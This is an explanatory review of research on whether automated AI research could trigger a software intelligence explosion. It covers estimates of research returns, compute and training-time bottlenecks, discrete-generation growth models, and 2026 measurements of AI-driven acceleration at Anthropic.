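Eth and Davidson relied mainly on image recognition, where the compute needed to train a system to a given accuracy halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. The research group Epoch AI used this trend and the growth in the number of researchers to estimate *r* at 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem.

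These figures mostly describe the compute needed to train a system, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the compute needed to run each one. The two may fall at similar rates. In image recognition, OpenAI found that training efficiency doubled every 16 months and the efficiency of running a trained system doubled every 15 months.

Eth and Davidson then adjusted the estimates by judgement. They thought that improvements made after the main training run might double *r* and that new abilities might double it again, giving a range of about 1 to 4. They lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers also had more compute every year. They put the probability of a software intelligence explosion at 30 to 60% if hardware stayed fixed after full automation and nobody intervened. Their range was initially based on data, but the adjustments are as large as the differences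 they were trying to measure.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimated *r* for three fields, using the number of published papers as a measure of research effort. The central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals were 0.7 to 2.1 for computer vision, 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning and 1.1 to 3.2 for language models, the only interval entirely above 1.

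Ho and Whitfill acknowledged that paper counts are a poor measure of effort. Language models depend on a technique called residual connections, which drew heavily on computer vision research that a count of language papers leaves out. They also had only one average rate of improvement for each field, so they had to assume steady progress.

They also estimated *r* using figures from OpenAI since late 2022. Its spending on compute doubled about 1.9 times a year and its staff about 1.2 times, while the training efficiency of language models doubled about 1.6 times. If compute has two thirds of the weight, as they assumed, research effort doubled about 1.7 times a year, which puts *r* slightly below 1. This method counts compute as part of the effort but leaves out research done elsewhere, such as in universities. If university research grew more slowly, including it would raise *r*.

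The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether *r* is above 1. Most central estimates are, but the choice of inputs can move an estimate below 1, and a simple correction for fixed compute would put all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates there.

### Tenfold faster in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues used the three estimates to calculate how quickly progress might accelerate. Averaged across the fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. They assumed that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on how fast software improvements have recently raised training efficiency. Each doubling would then take about 76% as long as the last, and progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 8.5 doublings, or 17 months.

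The calculation assumes that AI does all the research and that nothing, such as a shortage of compute or data, slows it down. It also assumes that *r* stays the same while software becomes more than 300 times as efficient. But it starts from today's pace, which leaves out any immediate gain from adding millions of AI researchers. Eth and Davidson guessed that such a workforce might shorten the doubling time from about six months to one or two months.

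The value of 1.40 for λ is a more serious problem. It implies that twice as many researchers would make progress more than 2.6 times as fast, although Jones's model assumes that they get in one another's way. Ho and Whitfill called an exponent above 1 unrealistic and said that their data could not provide good estimates of the individual exponents, but they hoped that the ratio was more reliable. However, the speed of acceleration depends on the difference between the exponents, so a reliable ratio would not be enough to calculate it.

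If the ratio and the 4.5-month start stay the same but λ is 1 and β is 0.72, the tenfold increase takes about 23 months. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.36, it takes about 44 months. So even if *r* is right, the figure of a year and a half is sensitive to the size of the exponents, which the data barely constrain.

The tenfold figure also covers only software progress. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which simulates what follows full automation, assumes that half of recent AI progress came from software and half from additional compute. If so, software progress at ten times today's pace, with no growth in compute, would make overall AI progress about five times as fast as it is now.

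Using Jones's equation this way also takes it far beyond the conditions in which economists have tested it. They wrote it for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year, not a thousandfold in a few years. It sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so with enough of them it predicts almost any amount of progress in five minutes. Ho and Whitfill pointed out that researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish, and that some discoveries have to come before others. The equation is probably more useful for showing what acceleration depends on than for predicting when it will happen.

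### More researchers or better ones

Writing research labour as *C* × *A* treats better software as a way to run more copies of the same researcher. Ord therefore calls the result an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a "labour explosion", and says an intelligence explosion still needs its own model. He considers the equation something of a lower bound, because the AI could also spend research time making its successors more intelligent.

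Ho and Whitfill were more doubtful that the number of copies is what matters. For example, infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world. That example doesn't refute Ord, since the equation starts with AI that can already do all the research, and GPT-2 could do almost none of it. Estimates of *r* also come from periods when companies and universities added people of roughly the same ability, which is fairly similar to adding copies of a human-level AI.

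The objection is stronger when the work needs exceptional ability. Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that, under the standard equation, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If some discoveries need someone of Radford's ability, extra copies of a mediocre researcher may never make them.

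One response is to include ability in *A*. Eth and Davidson count a new ability as one doubling of software if it raises research output as much as doubling the number of copies would. This gives ability and efficiency a common unit, but nobody has measured how much an increase in intelligence adds to research output. It could add far more than extra copies would, which would raise *r*. But intelligence may also have improved much more slowly than efficiency, which would lower *r*.

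*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) instead assumes that each generation of AI can make only the easier improvements, as an apple picker might reach only the lower branches. A new generation quickly makes all the improvements it can, after which its returns diminish and human researchers again contribute to further gains. Progress therefore jumps with each new generation, with no lasting acceleration. The paper assumes plentiful AI labour, so the difficulty of the remaining work limits research.

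Tadepalli combines both kinds of improvement. In his model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a unit of compute does on those tasks. Research needs every task, so neither kind of progress can replace the other. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks faster, but the tasks left to people still hold up the research. Improving only capability spreads the same AI workforce over more tasks. For an explosion to happen on fixed compute, the returns for efficiency and capability must each be above 1, and the lower one determines how fast progress accelerates in the long run.

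The efficiency return is easier to calculate than the capability return. Tadepalli estimates that the efficiency of AI software doubles about 1.33 times a year and the staff of leading companies about 1.24 times, which gives an efficiency return of 1.07. For capability, he uses METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete 50% of the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person takes. He estimates that each doubling of that length automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. After removing the part of the trend that came from more compute, he gets a capability return of 3.45.

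Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges, both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws. He warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the draws, a result he considers more robust.

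His model only partly answers the objection. Within a single task, it treats better work as equivalent to cheaper work, so an AI with better judgement than any human at choosing experiments counts only as more efficient. The model also assumes that people always do some of the tasks, so it is unsuitable for studying fully automated research. It is more useful for studying the period before full automation, when both returns depend on trends that companies can already measure.

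The most important of these trends is how fast efficiency improves, which accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model. An explosion occurred in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Measurements of efficiency growth range from about 9% a year to more than threefold a year. The lowest comes from a study that retrained older AI designs with and without individual innovations. In that study, most of the efficiency gained between 2012 and 2023 came from changes whose benefits depend on the amount of compute, and only a gain of about 2.6-fold was independent of it.

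## What limits the speed of the feedback loop

When researchers have applied Jones's equation to AI, the only input that grows has been research labour. An AI company also needs chips for its experiments, people for whatever its AI can't do, data to train on, and months for each large training run. A shortage of any of these could slow the loop even if *r* is well above 1. Eth and Davidson thought the main obstacles were the fixed supply of compute and the time needed to train each generation of AI, though they saw plausible ways around both.

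### Compute for experiments

If a company has a million automated researchers but only enough chips for a hundred experiments, most of the researchers have to wait. They could use the time to choose and design those hundred experiments better, but it is unclear how far extra thought can make up for the experiments they can't run.

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, insight and experiments are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits output. Epoch AI argued, in a passage quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, that if the two are complements, an acceleration driven by software can last only until compute runs short. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate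 of σ for AI research, but noted that complements are common elsewhere in the economy.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first estimate. They replaced labour in the growth equation with research effort *F*, which combines research compute *K* with labour *L*:

*F* = [γ × *K*^ρ + (1 − γ) × *L*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here γ is the weight of compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes *K*^γ × *L*^(1−γ). The table shows how much research effort grows in an invented case where both inputs have equal weight and compute stays fixed while the number of researchers rises.

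| Researchers multiplied by | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

In the first column, effort can at most double, however many researchers the company adds. An explosion would then require new ideas to become easier to find as software improves, in which case even a fixed team of humans would keep speeding up. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires *r* to exceed 1, the familiar condition. If σ equals 1, *r* has to exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 3 if compute has two thirds of the weight.

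The estimate of σ comes from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between researchers and compute from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. A 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with a rise of about 2.6% in compute per employee, which gives a σ of 2.58. On that estimate, limited compute would not stop an explosion.

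But the companies may have bought all that compute because their models were growing. If an experiment has to be nearly as large as the biggest training run to be informative, the relevant quantity is the number of such experiments a company can run, and each one needed more compute as models grew. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments this way, they estimated σ at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments rises too.

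More efficient software doesn't automatically remove the limit on how many near-full-size experiments a company can run. If a new method halves the compute needed for an experiment, it also halves the compute needed for the largest run, and a company that uses the saving to train a bigger model can run no more near-full-size experiments than before. It could instead keep the model the same size and run more experiments, but the model would be weaker than the bigger one it could have trained.

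Neither estimate is solid. The data consist of 27 yearly observations of four companies, and the figures for research compute are mostly guesswork. Whitfill and Wu took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This amounts to assuming that the number of full-size experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the critical threshold of 1.

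The central question is therefore how large experiments need to be, and the evidence is mixed. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small training runs. But the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives fairly small gains at low levels of compute and large ones at high levels, so a small experiment could have underestimated its value. AI might also become better than people at predicting large runs from small ones, or find improvements that need few experiments. If it learned to extrapolate from runs a tenth of the size people need, the same chips could run ten times as many useful experiments. But a one-off gain like that would only raise the limit, so the extrapolation would have to keep improving for the acceleration to continue.

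### Tasks that AI cannot do

If AI does 90% of the work in a research project a hundred times as fast as people, and people do the remaining 10% at their usual speed, the project goes about nine times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would make it only ten times as fast. If AI takes over 99% of the work at the same hundredfold speed, the project goes about fifty times as fast, and the maximum speedup rises to a hundred. If the share left to people halves every year, the maximum speedup doubles every year. Tasks that are hard to automate are therefore a serious obstacle mainly if automation stalls.

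*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a whole economy. Its model has two feedback loops. In the first, progress or automation in one field of research makes research in other fields more productive. For example, better software might help engineers design chips, and better chips would run more AI. The second loop is financial, with higher output paying for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns to new ideas. This result holds even with bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

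In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, output becomes infinite within six years when all software research is automated, even if only 5% of the work in other sectors is. This means that a software feedback loop too weak to explode alone might do so with help from the rest of the economy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the related point that higher output can finance more compute and data collection, which eases shortages of both.

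Chan and colleagues point out that a company can use better software almost immediately, while better hardware usually depends on years of manufacturing and construction. A loop that needs new chip factories is therefore more likely to produce a takeoff lasting years than one lasting months. The argument also depends heavily on automation being "fast enough", and nobody has good data on which research tasks will be hard to automate or how much they would slow down the rest.

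### Data and feedback

Language models learned mainly from internet text and from examples written by people. A forecast that Chan and colleagues cite suggests that after 2028 there will be too little new internet text to keep AI improving even at today's pace. People may also struggle to demonstrate tasks that AI already does better than they do.

In fields where a computer can check the answer, AI companies use reinforcement learning, in which the model's own attempts can substitute for other training data. A better model can attempt harder problems. Much of AI research suits this method because an automated researcher can change a training program, run it and measure whether the new version learns faster.

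Feedback is harder to get in biology, because cell cultures grow no faster than before and the results are noisy and expensive. Other fields may have no reliable way to score an answer. Ord argues that even unlimited compute and perfectly efficient software might not make current AI designs excel at such work. He adds that training data lack much of what people know from context or cannot put into words.

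Benthall argued that a system cannot get new data by rewriting its own code. This seems a good reason to expect uneven progress, but a weaker reason to expect the loop to stop. AI research is one of the fields with quick feedback, so AI could become much better at improving AI while remaining mediocre at, say, running a hospital. Such a system might still fall short of superintelligence. The main uncertainty is whether skill in fields with quick feedback carries over to other fields, or at least helps AI find ways to learn them with less data.

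### Months for every training run

The largest training runs can last three months or more. Automated researchers, however capable, can't use their next model until it has finished training, so if each generation takes three months, there can be at most four a year.

A company can partly avoid this. It can repeatedly improve one large model through further training, better tools and better instructions, instead of training a new one from scratch. It can also shorten the main run by using more efficient methods. If efficiency doubles, a company with the same chips must choose between training the same model in six weeks and spending the full three months on a better one. Chan and colleagues cite both workarounds, but say it is unclear how far either can go.

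Ord calls the time that one round of the loop takes the generation time, and it varies widely. Developing a successor to EUV lithography, the technique for printing the most advanced chips, could take decades. Designing a better method for the main training run takes months. An AI can rewrite its scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. But the fast loops improve only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. A model that keeps rewriting its own scaffold will probably run out of useful changes unless the model itself also improves.

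Most equations for an intelligence explosion leave out generation time and treat improvement as continuous, so that each tiny gain immediately speeds up the next. Ord compares the feedback loop to a microphone placed near its own loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps. A continuous equation describes the howl well enough because these steps are so short, but it is less clearly suitable when each AI generation takes three months.

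### What a vertical asymptote requires

In the continuous equation with *r* above 1, efficiency becomes infinite on a definite date. On a graph, the curve rises towards a vertical line that it never crosses, called a vertical asymptote. Ord asks when this can happen if improvement comes in separate rounds. Let *T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃ and so on be the lengths of successive generations. He proves that capability has a vertical asymptote if and only if two things are true:

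- *T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … adds up to a finite length of time.
- Capability grows without bound as the rounds continue.

Each round of the feedback loop adds a finite amount of capability, so capability is still finite after any finite number of rounds. It can become infinite by a certain date only if the loop completes infinitely many rounds before then, which requires the lengths of the rounds to have a finite sum. If capability approaches an upper limit, even infinitely many rounds will not take it past that limit.

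An example from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, published in 1985, meets both conditions. Suppose AI researchers do all the work of making computers faster, and they run on the computers they improve. The first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

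Each doubling of chip performance has needed more researchers and more money than the last, and factories take time to retool. Without these limits, computers would become infinitely fast after four years if the first doubling took two years and faster AI researchers then halved the time needed for each one that followed.

Generations can keep getting shorter without producing an asymptote. If they last 1 year, ½ year, ⅓ year, ¼ year and so on, their total length grows without limit, although slowly, so there is no asymptote no matter how much each round adds.

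Suppose that no generation in Solomonoff's example can take less than three months. The second column below shows his original case, and the last two show invented variations. In the third column, capability still doubles every round. In the fourth, the gains grow, so capability doubles in the first round, quadruples in the second, rises eightfold in the third, and so on.

| Years from start | No minimum, doubling each round | Three-month minimum, doubling each round | Three-month minimum, growing gains |
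|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 | 64 |
| 4 | infinite | 32 | 32,768 |
| 5 | – | 512 | 35 trillion |

If each round of improvement has a minimum duration and doubles capability, growth settles into an exponential of four doublings a year. If the gain per round keeps growing, capability eventually outruns any exponential but is still finite on every date. Ord considers this kind of growth, faster than exponential but without an asymptote, the normal result of a strong feedback loop. The usual continuous equation can't produce it, because any faster-than-exponential growth in that equation reaches infinity at a finite date.

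The result also means that accelerating growth does not prove that AI ability is heading for an asymptote. A measure of ability could grow by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after without approaching one. Falling doubling times are not proof either, because if gains grow fast enough, the time it takes capability to double can shrink towards zero while every generation still lasts three months. Ord therefore suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times.

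Whether there is an asymptote is a poor guide to how dramatic the next few years would be. In one of Ord's examples, generations shorten very slightly faster than in the series 1, ½, ⅓, while the gains get smaller every round. Capability reaches infinity, but this would take about a hundred years if the first generation took one year. In the fourth column, capability has no asymptote but reaches 35 trillion in five years. The practical questions are how short a generation can become and how much each one adds.

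In the course Ord thinks most plausible, growth starts at today's human pace and accelerates as AI shortens each generation. When generations can't get much shorter, growth continues at a fast but steady exponential rate until it levels off near some ceiling. The ceiling might come from the physics of computing, but it could also be much lower, such as the best that neural networks can do on silicon chips. A mandatory wait between models would deliberately set a minimum generation time.

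These limits don't make the process slow. Even if AI made research ten times as fast and then sped it up no further, each year would bring a decade of progress.

### Progress in physical technology

Fast progress in AI software need not mean fast change in the world. Cotra suggests measuring the latter by imagining that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft. The measure is how many years of progress those fields would then make in each calendar year, at their average pace over roughly the past 20 years.

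On the fast view, AI first improves itself for some months while physical technology barely changes. The resulting superintelligence then takes months, weeks or even days to develop technologies that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, AI cannot accelerate that much through software alone. The feedback loop also needs robots, factories and power plants, so physical progress speeds up visibly before AI can do all of a scientist's work, and the world becomes unrecognisable over several years. Cotra suspects that most people who are sceptical about extreme risks from AI expect neither, and think automated science would make research modestly faster or just prevent it from slowing down.

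Suppose a new battery takes two years of thinking and eight years of building and testing. If AI makes the thinking instantaneous, the project takes eight years instead of ten, so progress is only 1.25 times as fast. To make ten years of progress every year, AI would also have to cut the building and testing to one year, by needing fewer tests, running more of them at once, or building automated laboratories. People who expect a fast takeoff think a superintelligence would find such methods quickly, while sceptics think most of the eight years would remain. The speed of software progress is little evidence for either view, because it doesn't show how many physical tests a far more intelligent designer would need.

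Chan and colleagues take an intelligence explosion seriously, but they accept that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because running scientific experiments, setting up supply chains for specialised materials and complying with regulations all take time.

### People and organisations

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) regard advanced AI as a transformative technology, but argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how quickly AI improves. Their chart of views on AI has one axis for how seriously someone takes its potential to transform society, and another for how seriously they take the obstacles between a new ability and its effects. They place themselves high on both axes, but think many heads of AI companies are high only on the first, for instance when those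 executives predict a century of progress within a few years.

The argument builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, which counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. A technology that is normal in this sense can still change almost everything, given enough time. Neely (2026) reports one of their examples in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials will still take years unless someone redesigns them. The delay is partly a choice, so governments and companies could shorten it if they wanted to. Kapoor and colleagues want serious institutional reform, but they also value institutions as a source of stability.

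The need to fit new tools into existing rules and habits seems to slow AI adoption in hospitals, courts and most large employers, but it is much less convincing as a limit on the feedback loop itself. An AI company can give a new model to its own researchers on the day training ends, without a clinical trial or a sales campaign, and it has a strong commercial reason to reorganise its work around the model. Slow adoption elsewhere could reduce the revenue that pays for chips, but it would not prevent a company from using the chips it already has.

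Real-world obstacles also slow some uses of AI more than others. Chan and colleagues observe that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. Someone who ignores the law can also skip the approvals that delay everyone else. Slow institutions therefore give society time to adjust to ordinary uses of AI, but they protect much less against deliberate misuse and can delay defences against it.

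## What measurements inside AI companies and forecasts show

An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as training ends, so the first signs of a feedback loop should appear inside the companies. The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's study of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

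### Twice the earlier pace

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

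The main public measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score for general ability. Since October 2025 that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations for that gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is probably measurement error. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The evidence that progress has nearly doubled in speed is therefore stronger for Anthropic than for the industry.

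METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It thought other factors probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025.

Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning behind these conclusions. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could speed up other developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions but acknowledged that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

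Anthropic's public statements were more cautious than its private ones. In the public version of an August document, it said AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

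The factor of 2 is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. A company crosses it when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, or the company expects it to be, and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold, though it agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

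### More code and how much more research

By September 2026, Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives an earlier share. According to the filing, the daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level.

Research did not become 45 times as fast, because researchers also choose questions, interpret results and talk to one another. If half of a researcher's time goes to work other than coding, and AI cannot speed that work up, even instant coding can at most double the pace of research.

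Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues do not all share his conclusions, examined what a given rise in code implies about research. He used Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions, researchers who used to spend half their time coding could finish at most twice as many projects, even if coding took no time, and would need at most twice as much code. That assumption can't explain an eightfold increase, so either extra code can partly replace other work, for instance by letting researchers test ten ideas instead of arguing about which one to test, or much of the extra code is worth little.

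For the first possibility, Kwa used the same kind of equation that economists use for labour and compute:

research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. If β is one half and AI helps only with coding, eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research per person.

This result barely depends on how easily code can substitute for other work. If it substitutes poorly, with an elasticity σ of 0.5, researchers move time from coding to other work, so AI must have made coding 23 times as fast to produce that much code. Output then rises 2.75-fold. If σ is 2, researchers spend most of their time coding, so AI need only have made coding 4.8 times as fast, and output rises 2.9-fold.

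The quality of the code is a bigger problem. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Correcting for this lowers Kwa's estimate to about 2. Researchers also write programs that they would not have bothered to write by hand, such as a viewer for the links between a project's tasks, and some may write more code because it is now fun. Kwa settled on about 2.5 times the output per researcher, counting only help with coding.

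Applying the formula to the newer figure of 45 would give 6.7, but this is only an illustration, because the two code figures have different baselines. The result also depends heavily on σ, which measures how well code can replace other work. Kwa's method is insensitive to σ only when code output has risen about sevenfold or eightfold.

### Asking the staff

Companies could ask their researchers how much AI helps them. In March 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a median fourfold rise in their output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions that figure and suggests that an outside organisation run such surveys, with a more precise definition of what they measure.

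In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) thought an earlier staff survey provided little evidence because of its sample size, its coarse questions and the way it framed them. People are also bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower.

Trials like that one now tend to underestimate the benefit of AI, because developers hold back tasks they do not want to do without it. In a newer version of the trial (METR, 2026), 30 to 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks for this reason. The trial therefore missed the tasks on which AI probably helped most, and METR considered its estimate a likely lower bound. Surveys, by contrast, tend to exaggerate the benefit.

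### Who leads the research

Another approach measures how much of the work AI directs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces an index of how much of the company's research and development AI performs. The Chinese technology site IT之家 explains the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from work records, internal messages and other documents for July 2026 and grouped them into categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated each category on a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

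By these ratings, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, meaning that it did most of a task from general instructions while people supervised. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but none of the work was fully autonomous. Using Claude to rate Claude's contribution could bias these percentages, although the rater's standards would have had to change a lot to produce the whole rise from February. In September 2026, OpenAI published a report on research acceleration inside the company. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) cites both companies' reports as evidence that AI agents are automating a large amount of AI research.

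Leading research takes judgement as well as coding. In an Anthropic experiment described by The Next Web, Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its success rate against the human researcher's choice rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

Jaffe and Sherburn measured one part of this judgement, the ability to design experiments and learn from them. They created eight AI research problems on topics such as selecting training data and modelling human preferences. The model under test described each experiment in words. A separate coding agent, the same one for every participant, then ran it on a single high-end chip and reported the result. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of chip time. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt set the standard.

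The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the best experts, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An AI attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human attempt. The efficiency of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that.

However, the quality of their final results improved at a steady rate, doubling every 14.6 months from 2023 to 2026. Recent models reach a good answer much faster than earlier ones, but their best answers have not improved to the same degree. This matters for takeoff because an explosion needs improvements to keep coming after the easy ones have gone.

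None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component. The models tuned, combined or modified known methods. But the human experts' submissions contained none either, so the test may give little opportunity for invention. Models also did worse without a clear score to aim at. When the experimenters hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts, who could see the scoring method. With only four problems, the fall could be due to chance.

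TasteVal gives every participant the problem, so it does not test the choice of what to study. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to judge which of two AI safety research proposals was better. The model Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' verdicts 60% of the time, compared with 77% for other human researchers and 50% for guessing. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write proposals using only literature available in 2025, then compared these with what researchers published in 2026. The models identified broad directions about as well as human research communities did but were much worse at identifying concrete approaches. Matching other people's choices is an imperfect test, since a better idea might be unpopular. Still, AI seems to be better at carrying out research than at choosing what to study.

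### What is behind the faster pace

If AI really has almost doubled the overall pace, it must be helping researchers far more than twofold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons that effective compute grows through both better software and larger training runs, so software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. She widened this range to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speedup are uncertain.

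Software progress depends on labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, and compute for experiments grows no faster than before, labour has to increase by the square of the speedup, so progress that is 2 to 3 times faster needs 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the help from AI must keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimated that AI would now have to multiply labour by perhaps 10. Each researcher would then get ten days' work done per day, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers.

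Anthropic's staff informally reported a speedup of about 12, close to Cotra's figure. This is weak confirmation, because people have judged their own speedups badly. Cotra's figure is much higher than Kwa's 2.5, but Kwa used data from several months earlier and counted only help with coding.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputed the assumption that compute for experiments had followed its old trend. If AI makes researchers faster, they have more ideas to test, so a company has good reason to give them more chips. He used an equation that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had proposed, in which software progress is proportional to

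labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling progress through labour alone requires about 3.5 times as much labour. If research compute also doubles, labour only has to double, and compute accounts for 45% of the gain. Tadepalli estimated that AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration falls below 50% when the extra compute is included.

METR had seen internal figures on training compute, so an argument from Anthropic's incentives does not refute METR's guess of 80%. The two may also divide the credit between AI and additional chips differently. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made its researchers faster, AI was an indirect cause of the purchase. Whether AI's effect was direct or indirect still matters for forecasts, because a feedback loop that depends on more chips is limited by how quickly they can be supplied.

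### How the forecasts moved

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a fictional company that automates its coding and then its research during 2027. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, they found progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, at which a year of the scenario takes about 18 months. A later grading put the pace at about 75%, or 16 months for each scenario year. The scenario's authors moved their own expected dates later, then earlier again during 2026. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress among them, gave even odds that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029.

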